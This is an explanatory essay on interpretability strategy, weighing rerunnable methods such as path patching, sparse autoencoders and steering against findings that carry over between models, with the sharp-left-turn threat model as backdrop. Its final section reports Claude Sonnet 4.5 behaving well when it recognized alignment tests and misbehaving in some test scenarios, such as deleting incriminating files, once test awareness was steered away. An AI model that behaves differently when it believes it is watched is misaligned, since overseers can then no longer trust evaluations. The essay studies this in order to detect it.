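# Interpretability methods that can be rerun versus interpretability findings that last: where to invest when the next model may work differently

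## Methods, findings and what a new model does to each

Developers design the process that trains a neural network, but they do not write the procedures that the trained network uses, and mostly they do not know what those procedures are. Interpretability researchers try to work them out by studying the network's internals. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set a practical standard for success: someone understands a network's decisions when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or do something else useful.

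Interpretability research is slow, and models change quickly. If the next model does the same things in the same way, only better, an explanation of the old one may still hold. If it does them differently inside (a *reorganization*), the explanation may be worthless, and the tools that produced it may or may not work on the new model. Funders and researchers therefore have to decide how much effort to put into explaining today's models and how much into methods that can be reused on later ones.

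### The circuit that picks "Mary"

GPT-2 small is an old language model with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it favours "Mary" as the next word. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how the model does this.

GPT-2 splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of 768 numbers, and 12 layers in turn read that list and add to it. The numbers at any one layer are the model's *activations*. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which copy information from one token's list to another's, followed by a block called an MLP, which transforms each token's list separately. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight in what it copies. At the end, the model turns the last token's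 list into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Across 100,000 sentences of this type, the correct name had a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the difference averaged 3.56.

A *circuit* is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out a particular task. Wang and colleagues traced this one to 26 of the model's 144 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. (Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.)

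| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by another route, using what the previous token heads wrote |
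| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Bring the signal to the last token, where it turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Take over the copying if someone disables the name movers |

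In short: find the names, cross out the one that occurs twice, output the one that is left.

When the team disabled every head outside the circuit, the remaining 26 preserved 87% of the gap between the two names. The circuit did less well on a harder test, in which the team removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether both got worse by a similar amount. They did for most choices of heads, but an automated search found sets for which the two gaps differed by as much as 3.09, which is most of the original gap. So the circuit leaves out parts of the model that can help with this task. The team also left the MLPs largely unexplained.

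### Path patching

The main procedure behind the table is path patching, which measures how strongly one part of a network directly influences another. For example, researchers can use it to test whether head 9.9 directly affects the final scores. The method compares the original input with a second one, here the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats.

1. Run the model on both sentences and store all the activations.
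2. Set up a new run on the original sentence. Freeze every attention head at its stored output, except 9.9, which gets its output from the altered sentence.
3. Carry out that run, letting the MLPs and normalization steps recompute.
4. Save what now arrives at the receiving part, in this case the final list of numbers behind the scores.
5. Run the original sentence once more with the saved values in place at the receiver, and measure the gap between "Mary" and "John".

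Without the freezing, a change in head 9.9 would also reach the output through later heads, and researchers could not separate its direct influence from its indirect influence. Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 sentence pairs and looked for heads that caused a large change.

"Interpretability in the Wild" traced the circuit backwards from the output. It first tested which heads directly affected the final scores, and found the name movers. It then tested which heads affected the name movers' queries, which help determine the tokens a head attends to, and found the S-inhibition heads. Two more rounds led to the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads.

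Path patching identifies which heads matter but not what they do. The team investigated their functions by studying attention patterns and devising a separate test for each class of head. For example, to check that name movers copy names in general, they computed what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

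Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, turned the technique into a general test for claims about where in a network a behaviour happens. A hypothesis $H$ lists the paths through the network that supposedly matter. The experimenter sends a reference input $x_r$ along those paths and a different input $x_c$ along all the others, then compares the result, $G_H$, with the output of the untouched network, $G$:

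$$\mathrm{AUE}(H)=\mathbb{E}\left[\delta\big(G(x_r),\,G_H(x_r,x_c)\big)\right]$$

Here $\delta$ is a measure of difference, and AUE stands for "average unexplained effect"; a perfect hypothesis scores zero. They tried this on the textbook account of induction heads in a two-layer model. These heads continue a sequence that has appeared before. The simplest version of the account explained only 28.2% of the heads' effect, and adding paths it had left out raised the figure to 48.6%. The test isn't specific to GPT-2 or to names, and it exposed a gap in an explanation that many people already accepted.

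### Features, SAEs, probes and steering

Attention heads are awkward units of explanation because a single head can do several unrelated jobs. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) estimates that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small do so. Individual numbers in the activations have the same problem. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more things than it has numbers by giving each thing a direction (a particular pattern across all 768 numbers) instead of a number of its own. This works so long as few of the things are active at once. A *feature* is a direction that stands for something, such as a concept.

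A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to pull features apart. One layer converts an activation $z$ into a long list of feature strengths $f_i$, and training keeps almost all of these at zero. A second layer rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions $d_i$, plus a constant $b$:

$$z \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b$$

One widely used sparse autoencoder (SAE) for GPT-2 small uses 24,576 features to represent activations of 768 numbers each. SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing GPT-2 small's activations with SAE reconstructions cut the model's performance by 10% when the SAE was trained on data for the task, and by 40% when it was trained on general text.

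SAEs have nonetheless improved the account of the name circuit. Wang and colleagues had shown that the S-inhibition heads transmit two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for its position, and that the position signal has the larger effect. When they reversed both signals, the gap between the names went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now preferred "John". They did not know what the position signal encoded, and guessed that it was mostly the distance between the name's two occurrences. Kissane and colleagues trained an SAE on every attention layer and found features that depend on whether the repeated name first appears before or after the word "and". They then checked this without the SAEs, by substituting attention outputs from other sentences. Outputs from sentences with new names and added filler, but the same arrangement around "and", preserved 93% of the gap, compared with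 43% for outputs from sentences that differed only in having "alongside" in place of "and".

A *probe* is a simpler tool, a classifier trained on labelled examples to read one property off the activations. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, trained one to predict when GPT-2 small would get the name wrong. It scored 0.929 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a classifier using the 100 most relevant SAE features did no better (0.927). The single feature that best tracked failure had the label "cryptographic keys". It was active almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of those 45 sentences. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi deleted the feature, accuracy on those sentences fell from 6.7% to 4.4% rather than rising, so the feature was at most a symptom of the failures. Probes have the same weakness,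 because they pick up whatever correlates with the label, whether or not the model uses it.

*Steering* means adding a vector, often a feature's direction, to a model's activations or subtracting it from them, and observing how the model's behaviour changes. OpenAI has steered with SAE features to reduce misaligned behaviour in a misaligned model and to increase it in an aligned one.

### What would be left without GPT-2

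Interpretability research produces findings, trained tools, methods and know-how. Suppose a much stronger model replaced GPT-2 tomorrow and nobody cared about GPT-2 any more.

A *finding* is a claim about how one or more particular models work. "Head 9.9 copies names" will always be true of GPT-2 small, but it doesn't apply to a model with different heads. The broader claim that some heads suppress the repeated name and others copy the remaining one might *carry over*, meaning that it still holds in the new model at that level of detail. This is more likely if different networks trained on similar data learn the same features and circuits, a hypothesis called universality. An even broader claim, "the model picks the name that occurs once", will hold for almost any new model, but it mostly restates the task. A finding that does not carry over can still be useful. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable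 Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) tests an automated way of finding circuits by comparing its results with the circuit of Wang and colleagues.

A *trained tool* is something a method produces for one model, such as an SAE's dictionary or a probe. Trained tools carry over worst to a new model. A dictionary trained on activations of 768 numbers cannot process activations of another length, and even if the lengths matched, its directions would almost certainly represent different things. Kissane and colleagues had to train a separate SAE for the larger model Gemma-2B. The old feature labels might suggest what to look for in the new model, but researchers would still have to train a new dictionary.

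That training recipe belongs to the *method*, a procedure for producing findings that is explicit enough to apply to other models. To *rerun* a method is to apply it to a new model, retraining any tools it needs. Path patching looks durable in this sense. Other researchers soon applied it to a different task, and in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reported a circuit with mostly the same components. But a method that can be rerun may still be hard to apply to other questions. Wang and colleagues had a task with a one-word answer, an obvious way to score it, and names, places and objects one token long, so that the original and altered sentences lined up exactly. A question like "is this model planning to mislead its overseers?" has none of these advantages. Sharkey and colleagues complain of "streetlight interpretability", the habit of choosing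 tasks because they are easy to study. Even in GPT-2, disabling all three name movers shrank the gap by only 5% because the backup heads compensated, so that experiment alone would have made the three most important heads in the circuit look nearly irrelevant.

*Know-how* is what researchers have learned to do that the written procedure omits. For instance, Wang and colleagues learned that replacing an attention head's output with zero gives noisy results, and that replacing it with the head's average output on sentences with three unrelated names works better. According to Sharkey and colleagues, working out what the important parts of a model do still relies on intuition and repeated attempts, most of which never appear in the published paper. Teaching preserves some of this know-how. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, for example, Neel Nanda went through Wang and colleagues'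 paper with three of its authors. Know-how may well outlast everything else on the list, although researchers who trained on attention heads could be slow to notice when heads stop being the right place to look.

### Why durability matters for safety

One of the main hopes for interpretability is that it will catch dangerous behaviour that testing a model's outputs can miss, such as deceiving users or deliberately underperforming on an evaluation. A developer who relies on a probe or a circuit for this needs it to work on the newest and most capable model, but researchers usually developed it on a different model.

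The bleakest version of this worry is the "sharp left turn". Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicted that AI systems will at some point start to work very well far outside the settings of their training, and that their alignment will not generalize along with their capabilities. In a follow-up post Soares added that this would probably break many of the alignment properties a system already had. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn Threat Model*, reduced the idea to three claims:

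1. Capabilities will generalize far, to many domains that training never targeted. (Two optional additions are that this happens in all domains at the same time, and that it happens in a sudden jump.)
2. Alignment techniques that worked before will fail during the transition, because the new system gets its abilities from something new or reaches a qualitatively higher level.
3. Humans will be unable to intervene, either because they do not notice in time or because they notice and cannot fix the problem fast enough.

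The second claim is about alignment techniques in general, and for interpretability it could mean several things. It might hold only for findings. In that case, the stronger model would complete the sentence by some new route and the table of 26 heads would be useless, but rerunning path patching on the new model would reveal the replacement. The only loss would be the work and time needed for the rerun, though the time matters a great deal if the third claim is also true.

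Methods might also fail on a new model. Krakovna and colleagues think one way capabilities could generalize far is through a system that improves by writing notes to itself, outside its training process. Path patching follows influence through a single pass of the network, but much of what such a system did would depend on text it had written many passes earlier. A perfectly executed rerun could therefore return a correct circuit for a step that hardly mattered. If findings and methods both failed, researchers would have neither an explanation nor a quick way to get one, and would have to fall back on know-how.

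This is all hypothesis, and people who have thought about it for years disagree. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the dispute, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities do. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy and supervision AI systems will have, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

One of the distillation's authors later rejected the strong form of the second claim. This author still endorsed the breakdown into claims, but thought a catastrophe requires only a weaker version of the second, in which techniques somehow fail to apply to more powerful systems. For example, interpretability tools might not detect deceptive reasoning. The author expected that most such failures would not come from techniques being fundamentally inadequate for the transition. If so, a tool could miss deception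 in a model that had barely reorganized, because the tool had never been good enough at detecting it.

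## The case for findings: different models learn similar things

On the podcast AXRP in 2023, host Daniel Filan described to Neel Nanda two ways interpretability could help with safety. In the first, developers train a model and use interpretability tools to check whether it is thinking in a good or a bad way. In the second, people have done so much interpretability work that they already know a good deal about how deep learning goes before they train anything. The first requires methods that work on the model at hand, while the second requires findings that hold in more than one model. The usual reason to expect such findings is the universality hypothesis.

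### A periodic table or a handful of models

The classic statement of this idea is in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020): "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The team, then at OpenAI, had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, mostly in an image classifier called InceptionV1. One main example is a family of neurons that each respond to curves at a different angle. The team examined the connections between neurons to infer a procedure for detecting curves, then set the weights by hand to follow it. The handmade detectors behaved much like the originals.

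They also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, image models with different architectures. The same four models contained "high-low frequency detectors", which respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smoothness on the other, apparently to help find the edges of objects. These are better evidence than the curve detectors because the team had not anticipated them and so was not looking for them.

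Olah and colleagues nevertheless called their evidence anecdotal. They suspected that universality was likely true, but did not know whether a few simple visual features were typical. Showing that *circuits* recur would take more work, because researchers would have to find matching features across several layers of several models and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each.

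The essay is also explicit about what universality would mean for research:

- If it is true in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features", which they would observe and catalogue across models. Work on one model would then pay off in many others.
- If it is mostly false, they would have to focus on a handful of models of particular importance to society and "hope they stop changing every year".
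- In between, some lessons would transfer and researchers would have to learn others from scratch for each model.

"Zoom In" compares the second case, in which universality fails, to a world where every animal species has a completely unrelated anatomy. Biologists there might seriously study only humans and a couple of domestic animals. Circuits research could survive in that case, but it would have to choose its models much more carefully.

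### Why training might push models together

Curve detectors in four image models don't show that future language models will resemble present ones. The case is stronger if there is a reason for training to produce similar results, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers one. It argues that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. In the paper's analogy to Plato's cave, the training data are shadows on the wall, and the networks gradually recover the things that cast them.

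Their definition of similarity matters here. A network turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$. For any two inputs, the *kernel*

$$K(x_i,x_j)=\langle f(x_i),\,f(x_j)\rangle$$

multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives a measure of how alike the network treats the inputs. Two networks have similar representations if their kernels agree about which inputs are close together. Huh and colleagues suggest that three pressures push kernels towards agreement:

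1. *Many tasks.* Every task rules out some representations, so fewer representations are good enough for a thousand tasks than for ten. Predicting text amounts to a great many tasks at once.
2. *Capacity.* If there is a best representation, a large model is more likely to get near it. Two small models may both fall short, in different ways.
3. *Simplicity.* A large network could fit its data in many needlessly complicated ways, but deep networks tend to find simple fits, and Huh and colleagues hypothesize that this tendency strengthens with size.

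They also work through an idealized case. Suppose the world is a sequence of separate events, and every picture or sentence corresponds to exactly one event. Train a network to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. With enough data and a smooth enough world, the best solution satisfies

$$\langle f(x_a),\,f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(x_a\mid x_b)}{P(x_a)}+c$$

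where the probabilities describe what occurs near what, and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is called pointwise mutual information. If stop signs turn up near junctions eight times as often as chance would predict, it equals $\log 8$. Because every observation stands for exactly one event, the value is the same whether the observations are photographs or sentences. A network trained only on images and one trained only on text should therefore end up with the same kernel, up to a constant.

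Real data aren't like this, because a caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and no photograph conveys a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues accept that models with access to different information cannot converge completely. They also limit their argument to systems that are good at many tasks, since a specialized system may do better with shortcuts, and they think limits on energy and computing power could make such shortcuts more important. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) disputes this last point. Its theoretical analysis identifies task diversity as the main cause of convergence and suggests that energy limits might even help by removing superfluous activity. Huh and colleagues also mention that models may converge because AI researchers share habits and hardware, in which case the similarity could disappear when the habits change.

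If the hypothesis is right, the next generation of models should be more alike than the last, because all three pressures grow with scale. That would be good news for anyone worried about reorganization. It is less encouraging for people who study GPT-2 small, since Huh and colleagues think it reasonable to suppose that a model with a million parameters detects a dog quite differently from one with a billion. A catalogue would be more likely to last if researchers compiled it from large models.

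Similar kernels don't guarantee similar circuits. Rotating all of a network's activations together changes every individual number but leaves the kernel unchanged, so agreement between kernels doesn't imply that any particular neuron or attention head recurs. Two networks could also reach the same representation by different steps. The hypothesis supports expecting models to represent similar things in a similar arrangement, but it gives much weaker support for expecting a later model to contain the 26-head name circuit.

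Olah seems to have expected models to eventually stop converging on human concepts. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which another researcher wrote after long discussions with him, stronger models had so far tended to have crisper concepts. InceptionV1, for example, was easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. Olah thought this trend would continue until roughly human-level performance, after which concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien. On this view, a catalogue of concepts would improve for years, then start to cover less of what new models learn around the time people needed it most.

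### The first alien mind is the hardest

The interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim makes a case for findings that doesn't require different models to match in detail. Nobody can write an ordinary program that speaks English, let alone one that reasons, and nobody knows how GPT-2 produces English. Heimersheim therefore expects the first AI with advanced language to be much harder to understand than the second, just as a first alien mind would be harder to understand than a second. Image models don't really count as the first, since they seem much less capable.

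Heimersheim used this argument to explain why interpretability methods that work on only one architecture are not a great worry, but it also supports detailed work on present models. If the main obstacle is that nobody knows what an explanation of fluent language would look like, then one complete example would help with every later model, including those that use different circuits. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks, similarly suggests, on a smaller scale, that an interpretable GPT-1 would teach researchers a lot about how to create an interpretable GPT-2.

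This argument is plausible, but it depends on something nobody has achieved yet. Wang and colleagues' circuit is far from a full explanation of how GPT-2 produces English. It's also unclear how much of the benefit would come from the findings themselves. Researchers who had understood one language model would have better instincts about what to try on the next, but they might also acquire those instincts by developing methods. The argument is strongest for work that aims at a complete account of some substantial ability, and weaker for work that adds another small circuit to the list.

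### One well-understood model at each level

A reply to Heimersheim proposed doing without universality. On this view, what matters for safety is that people understand at least one model as capable as GPT-4, not necessarily GPT-4 itself, and have a good enough case for using that model. Findings would not have to carry over to other equally capable models, because people would not be relying on them.

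This resembles the fallback in *Zoom In*, where researchers concentrate on a few important models, except that developers would choose to keep a model in place instead of hoping that it stays. Keeping a model in place also gives developers a reason to build models that are easy to understand. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* describes how its author and colleagues train small models from scratch with few internal connections. They can explain behaviours about as complex as the choice of "Mary" with roughly half a dozen attention channels and neurons, whereas the name circuit has more than two dozen heads of 64 channels each.

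Developers would have to agree to use the model that researchers understand, but a company whose own model is slightly better or cheaper to run has an obvious reason not to. The understood model would also have to be competitive, and the evidence is discouraging. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* concedes that its approach cannot itself scale to the most capable models, and Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) finds no sign that techniques for building inherently interpretable models will become cheap enough to use at that level. Researchers would also have to start again at each new level of capability. If each level lasts a year and a thorough explanation takes three, developers would have to wait for the explanation or go ahead without it.

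### Circuits and general regularities

Superposition is the packing of more features into a layer than it has dimensions. It describes how networks represent things in general, while the name circuit is specific to one model. Someone can therefore doubt that circuits will carry over to new models and still expect to find superposition in them for a long time.

Olah and colleagues came across superposition while studying how InceptionV1 detects cars. A neuron in one layer detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Cars and dogs rarely appear together, so later layers can still distinguish them. Sharing neurons this way lets a layer represent more features, because a space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles to each other, but the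 number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with $n$.

The circuit that detects cars depends on the training images, the architecture and probably some luck, but superposition doesn't. A more capable model presumably has more to represent, so there is no obvious reason for superposition to go away.

The finding of superposition has already survived one large change, from image models to language models. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, recounts in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) how the company made this switch in 2021. Its researchers soon found neurons that stood for recognizable words or concepts, but the vast majority were an incoherent mixture, which they attributed to superposition. Progress stalled until they and others borrowed sparse autoencoders from signal processing to separate the mixture. Anthropic later used them to find more than 30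 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. The old circuit for detecting cars would not have helped with this work, whereas the general finding explained why the neurons made no sense and what kind of tool to look for.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which has given up on complete reverse-engineering as its main goal, makes a similar distinction. The team says that much of the field's work transfers poorly, and it does not consider GPT-2 small a good default for research because the model's quirks may not generalize. But for people who expect future AI to be very different, it recommends topics that have stayed relevant for years and across architectures, such as superposition.

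General findings say little about any particular model. Knowing that a model uses superposition, for example, doesn't tell us whether it is lying. General regularities are also hard to look for directly. *Zoom In* discusses "motifs", patterns that recur in many circuits. One is to handle two cases separately and then combine them, as InceptionV1 does with dogs facing left and right. Olah and colleagues thought that motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits, but that finding them would first require a solid base of well-understood circuits. If so, even researchers who want only lasting findings must first do a good deal of work on circuits whose details may not apply to later models.

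Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 debate among safety researchers, one participant pointed out that researchers had found heads with this behaviour in models with up to 13 billion parameters, and took this as a sign that models have real structure. The sceptics replied that strict induction explains only perhaps 10–20% of what such heads contribute. Both sides can be right, because the same kind of head can recur in many models even if our explanation of what it does is badly incomplete in all of them.

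### If dangerous systems are not language models

Another objection in reply to Heimersheim was that language models may not be the kind of AI that leads to human-level systems. If so, research tied closely to them would help us understand something qualitatively weaker than those systems.

Google DeepMind answers that if very capable AI arrives within a few years, the first truly dangerous systems will probably be fairly similar to current language models. It adds that anyone who expects something wildly different should be less excited about almost all empirical safety work. The second point is fair and applies to methods as much as to findings, since path patching would also need rethinking for a system without attention heads. But the first point depends on short timelines, so it is not very persuasive to someone who expects very capable AI to take longer.

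Some interpretability findings have already outlasted a change in the kind of model being studied. When researchers moved from image models to language models, the detectors for curves and dogs stopped being useful, but superposition and the idea of features as directions carried over. Findings can also carry over between architectures. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) points out that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, which process text without relying mainly on attention. Engineers could use the finding because it identified something a language model needs to do, whatever its architecture. These cases don't guarantee that findings will carry over to the next kind of model, but they suggest which ones are worth investing in.

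### Hendrycks's objection

Dan Hendrycks, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks the project of explaining models from their small parts is misconceived. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) point out that meteorologists do not predict the weather by following molecules, and psychologists do not explain people neuron by neuron. Large AI models are also complex systems, with huge numbers of weakly connected parts, and they may contain no steps that a person could follow.

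In their essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave things out. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation fills perhaps a kilobyte. If the explanation really captured the model, the model could probably have been far smaller. What it leaves out will mostly be unusual cases, which are often where the danger lies. They also argue that the field's record is poor. In their account of a 2023 DeepMind study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, researchers took months to find a group of components involved in one task, and these components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

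Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up. This is a good answer to the claim that the task is hopeless, because researchers can rerun a network exactly and change any part of it, which no biologist can do with an animal. But it does not answer the argument about compression, because a system can be deterministic and fully visible and still have no short description. Amodei lists cellular automata, grids of cells that follow simple fixed rules, among the systems that people understand in principle but not in detail.

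Defenders of findings can reply that the objection mostly concerns complete explanations built up from small parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend looking for rules that generalize at a higher level, and favour *representation engineering*, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons. *The limited upside of interpretability*, which makes an earlier version of the objection, likewise argues that coarse models of a complex system have a realistic chance of making robust predictions in new situations. Both positions are compatible with investing in general regularities, and count mainly against the periodic table of circuits.

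The 2023 debate suggests that unusual cases are a bigger problem for findings that carry over between models. One participant roughly estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 that captured less than 98% of its improvement over a crude word-frequency baseline on ordinary text would describe something no better than GPT-3.5. On a similar scale, even GPT-2 small achieves most of GPT-4's improvement. Findings from older models could therefore account for nearly everything a new model does and still miss all the abilities that make it more dangerous. Another participant found the point compelling but suspected that the differences that matter for safety are concentrated in a few crucial places, where the stronger model succeeds and the weaker one fails. Researchers could study those places directly, but only in the new model, because the old one has no working mechanism there to explain.

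## The case for methods: results on today's models as tests of tools

If the abilities that matter most for safety exist only in the newest model, researchers will have to study that model, and the most they can prepare beforehand is a method for doing so. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind takes roughly this view. In the December 2025 post that announced its turn away from complete reverse-engineering, the team distinguishes between projects that contribute understanding and projects that contribute methodology, meaning insight into how to solve a type of problem. The team thinks interpretability's safety-relevant contributions have mostly been to methodology. Facts about a model that is far from future systems are rarely useful in themselves, but a technique's success in uncovering them is evidence about the technique.

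The team's own example is a project it supervised in which Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando used SAEs to study hallucination. They unexpectedly found features that seemed to track whether the model knew any facts about the person or thing in the text. Steering with these features made the model invent answers where it would otherwise have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to simple questions. The features were more convincing because the search for them had made no reference to refusing to answer, whereas anyone who searches for a vector that disrupts "I don't know" will probably find one. The team thinks the project taught people something about hallucination, but that it mattered more as evidence that SAEs can reveal things nobody was looking for.

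This argument also depends on results about tools carrying over from one generation of models to the next. If SAEs revealed unexpected things about one generation but were useless on the next, the entity study would become outdated as quickly as a list of attention heads. Investing in methods is a bet that facts about tools change more slowly than facts about models. That bet is reasonable for tools that rely on few assumptions about how a model works, but only experience with new models can confirm it.

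### Why Google DeepMind cut back on SAEs

The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. It measured progress mainly by how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations from a given number of active features. The scores improved, and the team scaled SAEs up to its largest models without problems. But in the first six months the team learned little about whether SAEs offered an interpretable account of any activation, because nobody knew what a lower but still substantial error meant. By then anyone with enough computing power could rerun the method on a new model, but the benefit of doing so was still unclear.

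The team now judges methods by *proxy tasks*, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal concerning future ones. It considers a proxy good if success on it would convince you that you were closer to the goal. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, tried this on SAEs in early 2025. Their task was to detect harmful requests, including those disguised with jailbreaks (wording that gets a model to drop its safeguards). They expected a classifier using a few interpretable features to pick up fewer accidental patterns than a probe on the whole activation, and so to work better on unfamiliar prompts. They trained on about 4,000 prompts, using activations from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and tested on 3,850 prompts from other datasets with different jailbreaks.

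- The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts.
- A classifier using one SAE feature couldn't even fit the training data.
- A classifier using about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.
- Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

A linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE was discarding information that mattered. SAEs did help in one way, by exposing accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as how often they ended in brackets, which the team then removed. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple alternatives could find such differences about as well.

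Smith and colleagues say this experiment alone would not have changed their course. But other groups had reported similar disappointments with SAEs for probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods. The team made basic SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in a talk that SAEs are pretty great for generating hypotheses about a system you don't understand, but do worse than probes and steering vectors when you already know which concept you want to detect or change (Nanda (2025), *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*).

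Someone investing in methods hopes for results like this one. It came from particular models, but it is a claim about which tool to use, and anyone with a new model can check it by running both tools.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the missing misbehaviour

Google DeepMind's main example of useful interpretability is work by a competitor, Anthropic. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well when it recognized one. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested, and misbehaviour returned to roughly 8%.

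The procedure is simple:

1. Write two prompts that differ mainly in the concept. In one pair, the first prompt describes the assistant as undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, and the second describes it as having a conversation with a user.
2. Run the model on both, take the activations at the last token of each, and subtract: $v = a_{\text{test}} - a_{\text{real}}$.
3. Run the alignment tests, replacing the activation $a$ at every token with $a - \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.
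4. Adjust $\alpha$ until the behaviour changes noticeably but the output doesn't turn into nonsense.

Google DeepMind draws several lessons from this. The researchers' very incomplete understanding of Sonnet 4.5's internals was enough to suppress its test awareness. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, despite years of work on SAEs. The real goal is to suppress test awareness in much more capable models, which nobody can study yet, and Sonnet 4.5 was one of the best available stand-ins.

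Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* supports the headline numbers, but its full results are more mixed. Both numbers come from one set of 100 artificial scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting incriminating files while nobody is logging. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested more than 80% of the time and misbehaved in none of the scenarios. Anthropic tried steering with 14 vectors. All reduced the remarks, but most left misbehaviour at zero or raised it only to between 1% and 5%, and the highest rate was 8–9%. Steering with ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones caused no misbehaviour, so the effect wasn't just a result of disturbing the model strongly.

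Even the highest rate was below the older Claude Sonnet 4's rate of roughly 11%. The effect also depended heavily on the test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering produced one or a few bad actions, while Sonnet 4's rate was above 40%. In tests about financial crime, steering produced none. Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested explained part of the model's apparent improvement, and that much of the rest was probably real.

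The card is also weak evidence that simple vectors beat SAEs. Ten of the 14 vectors were SAE features and four came from pairs of prompts. Anthropic scaled the two groups differently and tuned the strengths ad hoc, so this was not a controlled comparison. In a second experiment, an automated auditor held longer conversations with the model, and two vectors stood out for increasing several kinds of concerning behaviour. One came from a pair of prompts about fictional and real scenarios, and the other was an SAE feature for fake or suspicious content.

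SAEs had also helped to raise the question. When Anthropic compared the final model with an earlier training snapshot, features for fake and fictional material were among those whose activity on the alignment tests had grown most. Nanda told the audience that the field's ambitious work had been basically useless here. That seems too harsh, since SAEs came out of that work. The audit better fits Nanda's other claim, that SAEs are good for finding out what to look at.

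Anthropic could apply the same steps and the control with random features directly to the next model. It could not reuse the vector, which consists of Sonnet 4.5's own activations, but replacing it takes two prompts and some tuning. The SAE was partly reusable, because Anthropic trained it on one snapshot and found that it worked about as well on others, even after a good deal of further training of the same model.

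Another Anthropic system card has a section on inhibiting internal representations of evaluation awareness, so the company appears to have rerun the procedure. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than its predecessors. It also reports that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, although the effects on behaviour have been modest so far.

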